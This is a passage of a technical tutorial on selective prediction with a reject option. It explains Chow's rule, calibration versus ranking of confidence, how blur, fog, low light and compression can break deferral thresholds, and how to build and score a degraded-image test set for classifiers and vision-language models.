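# Selective prediction on degraded images: testing whether a model still knows when to defer

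## How a deferral rule works and how degraded images can break it

In selective prediction, also called classification with a reject option, a machine-learning model answers only some inputs, and a person or another system handles the rest. A deferral rule sorts the inputs. If a confidence score is high enough, the system gives the model's answer, and otherwise it passes the case on. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays might report on the scans where its confidence is high and send the others to a radiologist.

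Deferral rules go back to early machines for reading characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference, assigned a weight to each kind of outcome (an error, a rejection, a correct reading) and looked for the best possible system under those weights. He assumed that the statistics of the noise in the signal were known, but the builder of a modern vision system doesn't have them. The builder usually sets up the rule on clear photographs, and the system then receives images that are blurred by camera shake, poorly lit, or heavily compressed by a messaging app. Accuracy drops on these images, as expected, but accuracy figures don't show whether the rule still defers on the right cases.

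### The parts of the rule

A classifier is a program that maps an image x to one label from a fixed list. Alongside the label the system computes a confidence signal s(x), which can be any number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. For a neural network the usual choice comes from its last layer. That layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each of the K possible labels, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

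p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network outputs the label with the largest of these numbers, and that number serves as the confidence s(x). The deferral rule compares s(x) with a threshold τ. The system answers if s(x) ≥ τ and defers otherwise.

Coverage and selective risk describe the result on a set of N images:

coverage = (number of images with s(x) ≥ τ) / N

selective risk = (number of wrong answers with s(x) ≥ τ) / (number of images with s(x) ≥ τ)

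Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define coverage and selective risk in a more general form, where some mistakes can count more than others. Selective risk is undefined when coverage is zero, since there are no answers to be wrong. Raising τ lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers selective risk too, but only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that a stricter rule also rejects correct answers, and that handling many rejections soon takes more time than an application allows.

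### Chow's rule

The best threshold follows from two costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and a deferral d, somewhere between 0 and 1. Write p(x) for the probability that the answer on image x is right. Answering then costs 1 − p(x) on average, and deferring costs d. Answering is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

1 − p(x) ≤ d, that is, when p(x) ≥ 1 − d.

Under Chow's rule, a system with d = 0.1 should answer only when the probability of being right is at least 0.9. The rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for each image, so no other rule based on the same images can have a lower expected loss over all of them. With real costs, d is the cost of deferring divided by the cost of an error. If a missed defect costs a factory €200 and an inspector's look costs €5, then d is 5/200, or 0.025, and the threshold is 0.975.

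The threshold limits the chance of error on each accepted answer, while selective risk is the average over all accepted answers. At a threshold of 0.9, each accepted answer has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. Most have a smaller chance, so the selective risk is below 10%, often far below.

Many builders cannot assign a cost to an error and would rather require that at most 1% of the answers be wrong, or that the system answer at least 80% of the images. Franc and colleagues proved that these versions lead to the same kind of strategy as the version with costs: choose the label with the lowest expected loss, rank the images by risk, and defer on those above a cutoff, choosing at random where needed for images exactly at the cutoff. Any signal that ranks the images in that order can therefore be used to build the rule. With known costs, the cutoff depends only on d, but with a target for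 risk or coverage it depends on the whole mix of images, so a new mix moves it even if every probability is exact.

All of this holds for true probabilities, but a real system has only estimates. Fumera and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes that overlap along a single measurement. In the overlap, the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. The rule then accepts patterns of the overrated class that it should reject, and rejects patterns of the underrated class that it should accept. Raising the threshold reduces the wrong acceptances but increases the wrong rejections, and lowering it does the reverse, so no single threshold corrects both errors.

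Their remedy was a separate threshold for each class. On 5,820 test pixels from satellite-style images of English farmland, covering five kinds of crop or soil, this gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they tuned the thresholds on those same test pixels, which favours their method because it has five thresholds to adjust and Chow's rule has one. This makes the experiment less convincing than the paper's diagram of the two overlapping classes.

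### What degradation changes

A corruption is a process that degrades an image without changing what it depicts, and its severity is how strongly it is applied. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, a 2026 study of medical vision-language models (models that take an image and text and answer in text), describes two families of corruption. One adds random noise to every pixel, and severity sets the spread of the noise. The other is a Gaussian blur, which smears each pixel over its neighbours, and severity sets the width of the smear. Both scales end at level 14, where the image is black. Each combination of corruption and severity is called a condition, and the clean images count as a condition too.

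Moving from clean to degraded images is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop or calibrate a system and the data it processes in use. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, separate two kinds. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the correct labels are still on the classifier's list, as when a dog-and-cat classifier is given a blurred photograph of a dog. Under label shift, as they use the term, the correct label is missing from the list, so every answer is wrong, as when the same classifier is given a sharp photograph of a heron. They keep the usual formulas for coverage and selective risk and compute them over the shifted data. A rule therefore has a separate coverage and selective risk for clean images, light blur and heavy blur, even if its threshold stays the same. Applying the threshold set on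 clean images to other images unchanged is called threshold transfer.

What happens to those numbers depends on two properties of the confidence signal that are easy to run together.

A confidence signal is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten answers with confidence 0.9 are correct. Its ranking is the order in which it places the answers, regardless of the exact values. A signal can be calibrated without ranking answers well, and can rank them well without being calibrated. For example, if a model is right on 80% of its images and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, its calibration is perfect, but the signal is useless for deferral because no answer ranks above any other. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives essentially this example. Conversely, if every value of a good signal is halved, the values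 no longer match the frequencies, but the order stays the same, so halving the threshold too gives exactly the same deferrals as before.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) generalize the second case in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They show that recalibrating with a function that preserves order does not change which images are accepted at any given coverage, so it cannot improve the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

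It can, however, change what happens at a fixed threshold, which is what systems in use have. Suppose the signal is calibrated in some degraded condition. Answers with confidence t are then wrong with frequency 1 − t, which is at most 1 − τ for answers that pass the threshold τ. The selective risk is therefore at most 1 − τ, however poor the ranking. Poor ranking reduces coverage instead. For example, if the confidence is always 0.6 and the threshold is 0.9, the system defers everything. But calibration on clean images does not guarantee calibration on blurred ones. Fisch and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, note that models with good calibration on familiar data can have considerable calibration errors after a shift.

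When a deferral rule works on degraded images, confidence falls because more answers are doubtful. Coverage then falls because fewer answers reach the threshold, while selective risk stays about the same.

### One threshold and 1,000 images

For example, a classifier might be right on 950 of 1,000 clean images and use a fixed threshold of 0.9. If 870 right answers and 10 wrong ones reach the threshold, the system answers 880 images. Its coverage is 88% (880 of 1,000), and its selective risk is 1.1% (10 wrong answers out of 880).

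Now someone degrades the same 1,000 images, and accuracy falls to 60%, so 600 answers are right and 400 are wrong. The threshold stays at 0.9. The table shows three possible outcomes. Its last column gives the total penalty, counting 1 for each error and 0.1 for each deferral.

| Condition | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
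| Clean images | 870 | 10 | 88% | 1.1% | 22 |
| Degraded, case A: sound | 300 | 4 | 30% | 1.3% | 74 |
| Degraded, case B: ranking perfect, level unmoved | 600 | 240 | 84% | 29% | 256 |
| Degraded, case C: level falls, ranking lost | 180 | 120 | 30% | 40% | 190 |

In case A the rule works as intended. People have to look at 696 images instead of 120, which is a lot of extra work, but the answers the system does give are almost as reliable as before.

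In case B, every right answer still has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the ranking is perfect and the error-detection AUROC (the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one) is 1. But the confidence values have not fallen overall, and 240 wrong answers exceed the threshold that worked for clean images. A higher threshold that accepted only the 600 most confident answers would exclude every error, but finding it requires degraded images with known correct answers.

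In case C, confidence has fallen and the system defers 700 images, but it accepts 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The selective risk is therefore 40%, the same as for answering everything. If the ranking is equally bad across the whole confidence scale, no threshold helps, and deferring all 1,000 images gives the lowest total cost, 100. The current rule has a total cost of 190 in case C and 256 in case B, so both cases are worse than switching the classifier off for these images.

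Comparing mean confidence with accuracy can miss the fault in case C. Suppose the 300 answers that pass all have confidence 0.95 and the other 700 have 0.45. Mean confidence is then 0.60, equal to the accuracy, so the signal appears calibrated. But the answers at 0.95 are right only 60% of the time. Coverage does not reveal the fault either, because it is also 30% in the sound case. In case B, coverage falls from 88% to 84%, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

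Holding the risk steady is harder than it may seem. Let r be the share of right answers that pass the threshold and w the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

(wrong answers that pass) / (right answers that pass) = (all wrong answers) / (all right answers) × w / r

Degradation raises the ratio of wrong to right answers from 50/950 to 400/600, about thirteenfold. To keep the selective risk constant, w / r must fall by the same factor. It nearly does in case A, where w falls from 20% to 1% and r from 92% to 50%. If the signal instead separated right from wrong answers just as well as before, still passing 92% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the selective risk would rise to about 13%, more than ten times its level on clean images.

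### The two failures in real systems

Tests have found both failures, though rarely in such pure form. For vision-language models, there is more evidence of a confidence level that does not fall as images degrade, but much of that evidence is from 2026 and from small models.

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added synthetic fog in eight steps to 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They asked five open models of 2 to 5 billion parameters to pick the name of an object inside a red box from four options. In the thickest fog, with a visibility of about two metres, the accuracy of four models had fallen to chance (25%). Their mean internal confidence, read from the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, was still between 0.68 and 0.84. The confidence they stated when asked for a number averaged between 0.61 and 1.00. The fifth model gave low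 confidence throughout, and its internal confidence fell with its accuracy. Two of the five models ran on subsets of only 600 and 400 images. A mean of 0.84 also does not show how many answers would clear a particular threshold. But at chance accuracy, confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so a sound rule would defer nearly everything.

Larger models show something similar under a different kind of damage. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts several of a model's input channels, one after another, rather than degrading photographs. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its mean confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. This is close to the level failure of case B, though we can't tell from the averages whether the ranking was preserved.

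Showing that a deferral rule has failed requires counts of answered and wrong questions at the threshold, because median confidence can stay the same while enough answers fall below the threshold to keep selective risk in check. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about short videos, once with up to 18 frames of each video and once with 6. Median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the evidence. But at a fixed threshold, selective risk was about 9% in both runs, while coverage fell from 63.7% with up to 18 frames to 53.7% with 6. A sound rule behaves this way, so the rule may not have failed here. The estimate is loose, since the model answered only some 160 questions in the second run and got roughly 15 of them wrong, and missing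 frames are not the same as blurred ones.

Rabanser and Papernot tested how well image classifiers rank their answers by comparing accuracy at each coverage with the best that any ordering of the same answers could achieve. If a classifier is right 60% of the time, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to 60% coverage, and beyond that an accuracy of 0.6 divided by the coverage. At 84% coverage this is 71%, which is case B. The comparison therefore accounts for degraded images being harder. On small photographs in ten classes, with computed corruptions, measured accuracy fell farther below this ideal as severity rose, which means deferral became less effective at picking out the easy images.

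Some of that shortfall would remain even with the best possible confidence signal. The ideal curve assumes that a signal can separate every right answer from every wrong one, but heavy blur can make an image fit two labels equally well. The model then has to guess between them, and no confidence signal can identify which guesses happened to be right.

### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar images

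Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities. Builders use softmax outputs instead, as Liang and colleagues describe. Training pushes these outputs towards the right labels on the training images, but ordinary training does nothing to make them match how often the model is right on images unlike those. The softmax formula also returns numbers that add up to 1 for any input, including a black frame.

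*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that a classifier built from ReLU units can become almost certain of its prediction as an input moves farther from the training data. Most image classifiers use ReLU units or something close to them. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate, and in general one pulls ahead of the others without limit, so confidence approaches 1. With two labels, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and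 a gap of 8 gives 0.9997.

The flaw lies in this kind of network, not in classification itself. The same paper shows that far from the training data, networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular points, give every class almost equal probability. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that ReLU networks still have the problem after training on some unfamiliar data. They add a logit for an extra class that is designed to grow faster with distance than the others, and prove that this stops confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high.

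It is less clear how much of this applies to a blurred photograph. Pixel values are bounded, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and blur or underexposure often brings pixel values closer together. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers an explanation that fits such images better. Softmax confidence is known to be unreliable on unfamiliar data, yet it detects such data moderately well. The paper attributes this partly to deep networks filtering their inputs in a way that tends to lower confidence on unfamiliar ones. When softmax confidence did fail in the paper's experiments, it was more because the network's last layer represented unfamiliar inputs in much the same way as familiar ones than because those inputs were far from the training data.

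Blur could plausibly cause this kind of overlap, though Pearce and colleagues were writing about unfamiliar data in general. Suppose a classifier separates leopards from lions mainly by their spots. Strong blur removes the spots and leaves a large tawny cat, so the last layer receives nearly the same input as it would from a sharp photograph of a lion. The softmax output for "lion" is high because nearly all the sharp training photographs with that representation showed lions. It is too high for blurred images, because many blurred leopards share that representation. Pearce and colleagues found less overlap in networks with broad pre-training before the final task, so the size of the problem depends on the network as well as the image.

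Chow's threshold of 1 − d would still be optimal at every severity if the system had the true probability of being right on each degraded image. For example, if half the images that look like a particular blurred cat were actually lions, that probability would be 0.5 and the system would defer. Chow could assume that the designer had the noise statistics to calculate these probabilities, but the user of a trained network has to test how often answers at a given confidence are right, using images degraded in the same way as those the system will encounter.

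## Building a test set of degraded images

Testing whether a rule still defers on the right images requires running it on degraded images with known answers. The results can easily mislead. If the corruption is too weak, the model makes too few errors to evaluate a confidence signal. Degradation also has little effect on questions the model can answer without the image.

### Which corruptions

A sensible list of degradations reflects how images reach the system. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution to approximate phone photographs. A fixed camera above a conveyor belt would need a different list, perhaps including a dirty lens and a failing lamp.

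The corruption must also leave the correct answer unchanged. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) used Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, but dropped motion blur and zoom blur because these can change what a picture means. Motion blur may change the right answer when the question is whether a car is moving, but not when the question is which dish is on a plate. A dish-recognition test without motion blur would miss a common fault of hand-held photographs.

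How bad an image looks does not reliably predict how much a model's accuracy will fall. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open vision-language models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with 42 corruptions at three strengths, plus seven changes with no strength setting, such as flipping the image. One of its two question sets was MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. On MMBench, cutting brightness to a tenth lowered nine models' accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points at its mildest setting. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image to a larger size and from elastic distortion. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the small square patches into which these models divide an image, but they did not test this. Since most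 systems resize their images at some point, a test set should include resampling, even if people don't think of it as damage.

### How software blurs and compresses an image

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights form a small grid called a kernel and add up to 1:

blurred(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) × original(i − u, j − v)

The shape of the kernel determines the kind of blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a disk, so defocus blur uses a disk of equal weights. A disk with a radius of 3 pixels turns a single white pixel into a patch of 29 pixels, each with 1/29 of the original brightness. Motion blur uses a line in the direction of the movement, and Gaussian blur uses weights that fall off smoothly from the centre.

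The effect of a blur radius given in pixels depends on the size of the image. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is blurred with a radius of 5 pixels and then shrunk to a width of 448 pixels, the radius shrinks to about half a pixel, and the model receives a nearly sharp picture. Blurring the image after resizing is safer, as is setting the radius as a share of the image's width.

A JPEG encoder converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 coefficients, which run from the block's overall brightness to its finest detail. It then divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result. The quality factor scales the table. In the widely used libjpeg software, quality 50 leaves the table as it is and quality 10 multiplies its entries by five. For example, if a coefficient is 30 and its table entry is 40, the encoder at quality 50 divides 30 by 40, gets 0.75 and rounds to 1, which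 preserves some of that detail. At quality 10 it loses the detail because it divides 30 by 200, gets 0.15 and rounds to 0.

### Severity levels and their limits

The familiar 1-to-5 severity scale comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, and applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five strengths each, which gave the 75 degraded conditions of ImageNet-C. Where possible, the software varies the corruption between images at the same strength, for example by generating a different fog pattern for each one.

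To score a classifier, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severity levels of a corruption and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. They divide because the same level is harder for some corruptions than for others. A single score is convenient for comparing classifiers, but a test of a deferral rule should report each level separately, since a rule can work at level 2 and fail at level 4.

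The numbers also depend on which software produced the images. The Python library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, and the table lists that copy's values for images larger than 64 pixels alongside those of two later tests.

| Setting | ImageNet-C code in yamle, levels 1–5 | Saxena and colleagues, low / mid / high | Ferdous, levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 50, 20 | 30, 15, 7 |
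| Defocus radius, pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 3, 5 | not used |
| Spread of Gaussian noise (white = 1) | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | only with low light |
| Brightness multiplied by | no darkening | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, plus noise |

Saxena and colleagues' "high" JPEG setting is milder than level 2 of ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C code also uses different scales for different image sizes. For 64-pixel images, JPEG quality runs from 65 down to 25, so their worst level equals the mildest for large images. According to an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), results on images of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger ones. The table also shows that the "brightness" corruption in ImageNet-C only makes images brighter, so a system can pass the whole benchmark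 without being tested on an underexposed photograph.

Some corruptions are too severe for certain uses at level 5, the top of the scale. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses ImageNet-C, leaves out that level because the damage often hides the object to be recognized. Fog, by contrast, is too mild for certain uses even at level 5.

### Fog levels in metres

The fog study by Fauzan and Surya, which the previous section introduced, used a physical model in which visibility is a distance. Light from an object at distance z reaches the camera with a fraction t of its strength, and the fog fills in the rest with its own pale light A:

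seen = original × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−3.912 × z / V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast (exp(−3.912) is 0.02). Fauzan and Surya repeatedly halved V from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. The median depth of the scenes was 13.8 metres. At that distance, 42% of an object's light gets through when V is 62.5 metres, and 3% when V is 15.6 metres.

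They then matched each ImageNet-C fog level to a visibility by finding, for every image, the value of V that left the same amount of contrast. The medians for levels 1 to 5 were 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. Pooled over the models and two tasks, accuracy changed by 2.2 points across this range, compared with 55.4 in the physical sweep. Someone who used only the standard levels would therefore have concluded that these models cope well with fog. When the models had to name an object, accuracy stayed close to its clean value down to 62.5 metres and fell sharply between 15.6 and 3.9. For Qwen3-VL-2B, it was 97% at 62.5 metres, 74% at 15.6, 38% at 7.8 and 25% (chance) at 3.9.

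The conversion is rough. Within a single level, the equivalent visibility varied at least sixfold between images, even excluding the highest and lowest tenth. Fauzan and Surya had planned to use a different measure of contrast, but it gave 128 metres for level 1 and 152 for level 5, which would mean the fog was thinner at level 5. They replaced it after seeing that the uneven haze in ImageNet-C adds contrast of its own. The metres also rely on distances that a neural network estimated from single photographs, and the study has not been peer reviewed. But the finding that the five levels don't reach the collapse doesn't depend on the conversion, because accuracy barely changed across those levels.

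A test should therefore strengthen each corruption until accuracy reaches chance, where a sound rule defers on nearly every image. It should start with widely spaced levels, then add more where accuracy drops fastest. In the low-light test by Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 99% on clean images, 92% with brightness at 0.3 and 22% with brightness at 0.15, so nearly all of the drop fell between two neighbouring levels, where the test has no data.

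Accuracy need not fall each time the degradation gets stronger. Saxena and colleagues found at least one stronger setting that did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of their series on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, a harder set that requires more reasoning. They counted reversals of any size, and a single answer among the 532 MMMU-Pro questions moves accuracy by 0.2 points, so many of those reversals may be due to chance in which questions were sampled. Chance is a less likely explanation for glass blur, because its average harm shrank steadily from the low setting to the high one on both question sets. To guard against chance reversals, Fauzan and Surya also make a separate count of only those larger than two standard errors.

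### A darkened photograph and a dark one

Ferdous simulated low light by multiplying brightness by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.15 and adding Gaussian noise, and acknowledges that the resulting images are not photographs taken in the dark. They differ from such photographs in three ways.

A camera sensor's reading is proportional to the light that falls on it, but the pixel values in an ordinary image file are not, because the standard sRGB encoding uses more of its range for dark tones. On a scale where white is 1, a mid-grey pixel stored as 0.5 stands for about 21% of the light of a white one. Simple brightness filters multiply the stored value, so a factor of 0.15 turns 0.5 into 0.075, which stands for 0.7% of white. That is about 3% of the original light, whereas a real exposure with 15% of the light would have given a stored value near 0.20. Fauzan and Surya avoided this error when adding fog by converting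 the images to linear light first and back again afterwards.

The noise is different as well. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation, called shot noise, is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The sensor's electronics add read noise, which matters most in the shadows. Gaussian noise with one spread for the whole image has neither pattern. The ImageNet-C code in yamle has a shot-noise corruption that draws random counts, but it computes them from stored pixel values instead of linear ones and leaves the picture about as bright as before.

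Finally, the camera compensates for low light. It may keep the shutter open longer, which adds motion blur, or amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. It then smooths out the noise, along with fine texture, and compresses the image. A photograph taken in a dim room can therefore look bright and smeared.

These differences may determine what a test finds. Saxena and colleagues' models lost only 1.6 points when images were darkened to a tenth of their brightness without added noise, while the two models Ferdous tested fell from near-perfect accuracy to 22% and 42% when images were darkened to 0.15 with noise. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and questions differed, but it fits what the two operations do. Apart from rounding, darkening preserves the relative differences between pixels, which a network can in principle scale back up, whereas noise obscures them.

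A better simulation follows the order of events in a camera:

1. Convert the stored values to linear light and multiply by the share of light that remains.
2. Turn the result into expected photon counts and draw a random count for each pixel.
3. Add read noise, amplify if the camera would, and convert back to stored values.
4. Apply the noise reduction and compression of the intended device, as far as anyone knows them.

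Even this starts from a finished photograph that some other camera has already processed.

### Real photographs

With synthetic damage, the same picture, with the same known answer, can appear in every condition. Photographs from actual use don't allow this, but they contain faults that nobody thought to simulate. VizWiz is the best-known set of such photographs for vision-language models. According to Fauzan and Surya, it consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, which are often of poor quality, and many of the questions can't be answered from the picture. A model should defer on those questions, so VizWiz can test whether it does, which a synthetic set with an answer for every image cannot. But VizWiz does not vary one fault at a time. For fog, Fauzan and Surya point to driving datasets that match real foggy scenes with clear ones, though they did not use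 them.

A builder can also make a small paired set by photographing the same objects under normal and degraded conditions. With the camera on a tripod and the object fixed, the builder takes one photograph at normal exposure, others with a quarter or a sixteenth of the light, and one out of focus. The builder then takes a handheld photograph to get motion blur. If accuracy at a sixteenth of the light is much lower on these photographs than on the simulated ones, the simulation is too easy and needs more noise or more smoothing.

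### A task that needs the image

Saxena and colleagues also ran every model with the image removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model can therefore lose little accuracy on degraded MMMU-Pro images because it never relied much on the images. Averaged over all the corruptions, Qwen3-VL-4B even scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones. On questions that depend little on the image, a deferral rule could look safe whether or not it works.

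The form of the question matters too. Besides asking models to name the boxed object, Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was a bus. In the thickest fog, three of the models answered "No" to almost every such question, which gives about 50% accuracy when half the correct answers are "No". High confidence in "No" may therefore mean only that the model detects no bus. Asking the model to name the object reduces this ambiguity.

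Open-ended questions are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice questions, but multiple choice allows far larger samples because nobody has to mark the answers. Borszukovszki and colleagues kept their three open-ended question sets to 36, 29 and 13 items because they checked the answers by hand, more than 3,700 in total. Even in the largest set, one answer changes accuracy by almost 3 percentage points.

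### Controls

Four checks show whether the task measures what the model gets from the image.

- **A blank image.** The model gets the usual question with a plain grey picture. In the fog study's main run, accuracy on the naming task was then between 24% and 30%, close to chance.
- **A shuffled image.** The model gets the question with a clear photograph from another item. This catches shortcuts that a grey picture might not trigger, because the model still receives an ordinary scene. Accuracy was 25% to 29%.
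- **Wrong options matched for frequency.** If "person" is often the answer but seldom a wrong option, a model can score well by always choosing it. Fauzan and Surya drew the wrong options so that each category served as one about as often as it was the answer. Always choosing the commonest category would then have scored 29%.
- **A person.** If people can still name the object and the model cannot, the model has failed to use what is there. If people fail too, the information may be gone. Fauzan and Surya had no such comparison and list this among their study's limits.

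Fauzan and Surya's pilot, with 200 images and three models, shows why it helps to run the controls early. On blank images, the models scored 11% to 16%. Guessing on 200 four-option questions gives a score between about 19% and 31% in 19 cases out of 20, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The options themselves led the models towards wrong answers, as would happen if common objects appeared more often as wrong options than as correct ones. Without the blank-image control, the low scores in thick fog would have looked like an effect of the fog. The problem disappeared after they matched the options for frequency.

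The pilot exposed other faults in the design. One question had asked whether an object was present, which has no clear answer once something hides the object, so they replaced it with the question about the boxed object. They also thickened the outline of the box from 3 pixels to 8. In the main run, they drew the box after adding the fog so the fog could not hide it. They settled all these changes and recorded them in a file before running any model on the main set.

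### A worked test plan

Suppose a shop's phone app uses a vision-language model to identify a product from four options, and passes doubtful photographs to an employee. The builder has 1,500 clear product photographs with known answers and sets 500 aside for development. The builder then applies every synthetic condition in this table to each of the other 1,000.

| Condition | What varies | Levels | Conditions |
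|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | none | 1 |
| Underexposure, simulated in linear light | share of light kept | 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, 1/256, 1/1024 | 5 |
| Defocus blur | disk radius, % of image width | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 5 |
| Motion blur | line length, % of image width | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 5 |
| Shrinking and enlarging again | share of width kept | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 | 5 |
| JPEG compression | quality factor | 50, 25, 10, 5, 1 | 5 |
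| Underexposure, motion blur and JPEG together | all three | first, second and third level of each | 3 |
| Extra levels where accuracy falls fastest | as above | two for each single corruption | 10 |
| Blank and shuffled images | none | none | 2 |

That makes 41 conditions and 41,000 answers per model. The levels are starting values, which the builder checks in a pilot on 200 of the development photographs. The pilot leaves out the extra levels, so it has 31 conditions and takes 6,200 answers. If accuracy on blank images falls outside 19% to 31%, the answer options need repair. If accuracy at a corruption's strongest level is still above that range, the builder doubles the strength and retests. JPEG compression may never lower accuracy that far, since its quality factor stops at 1, and the builder should then report this with the results. The pilot also shows where to put the extra levels,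 and after that the plan stays fixed.

In the main run, each image keeps the same random seed for every model, so all models see identical damage. The files should be saved in a lossless format. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved theirs as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even their noise images contain some compression. They also warn that tuning on the test corruptions makes a model look more robust than it is, and they supply four other corruptions for development. The builder can develop the deferral rule on underexposure, defocus blur and JPEG compression, and keep motion blur and shrinking for the final test.

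For the real photographs, the builder photographs each of 200 products in five ways: normally, with a quarter of the light, with a sixteenth of the light, out of focus, and hand-held with visible shake. This adds 1,000 images. Two employees then each try to name the product in 25 images from each of the 38 degraded synthetic conditions, and they can also answer "can't tell". Each person's 950 images all come from different product photographs, because someone who had already seen a clearer version could answer from memory.

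## Scoring a confidence signal: which measures answer the deferral question

The builder judges the confidence signal from the answer, confidence value and right-or-wrong mark that the test plan produces for every image in every condition. Researchers use half a dozen measures for this, and the measures can give different results for which of two signals is better. Some depend only on how confidence ranks the answers, some on the confidence values themselves, and some also on how often the model is right.

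### The risk-coverage curve

Sort the n answers in one condition from most to least confident. Accept the first answer, then the first two, and so on up to all n. After k answers, coverage is k/n and the selective risk is

r_k = (wrong answers among the first k) / k

Plotting r_k against k/n gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows every trade-off between risk and coverage possible with the signal in that condition. Answers with equal confidence have to be accepted or deferred together, since no threshold can separate them.

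Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong. Ranking the answers from most to least confident, signal A puts the wrong ones 3rd and 10th, and signal B puts them 6th and 7th. A perfect ranking would put them 9th and 10th. The table gives the scores of all three rankings on the measures explained below.

| Measure | Signal A | Signal B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with at most 10% errors | 20% | 50% | 80% |
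| Coverage with at most 12% errors | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.112 | 0.031 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.030 |

The first two rows can be read directly from the curve. Coverage at a fixed risk α is the largest k/n for which r_k ≤ α. With signal A, the selective risk jumps to 1/3 at the third answer and then falls slowly, reaching 1/9 (11.1%) at the ninth. A builder who tolerates 10% errors can therefore use only two answers, while one who tolerates 12% can use nine. With signal B, both builders can use five. The curves cross, so neither signal is better for every purpose.

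Real classifiers differ in the same way. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared ImageNet classifiers using the largest softmax output as confidence. With at most 2% errors, one vision transformer could answer 61.9% of the images and another 36.2%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate classifier, never got its error rate below 5% at any coverage. At low coverage, its error rate rose again as the threshold became stricter, because some of its most confident answers were wrong.

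Coverage at a fixed risk is the closest measure of what a builder wants to know, which is how many images the system can answer safely. But it depends on the chosen α and, as signal A shows, can jump when one answer changes. It also overstates the signal's performance if the builder picks the threshold using the same answers used for scoring. A later section covers thresholds that have to work on new images.

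### AUROC: the order alone

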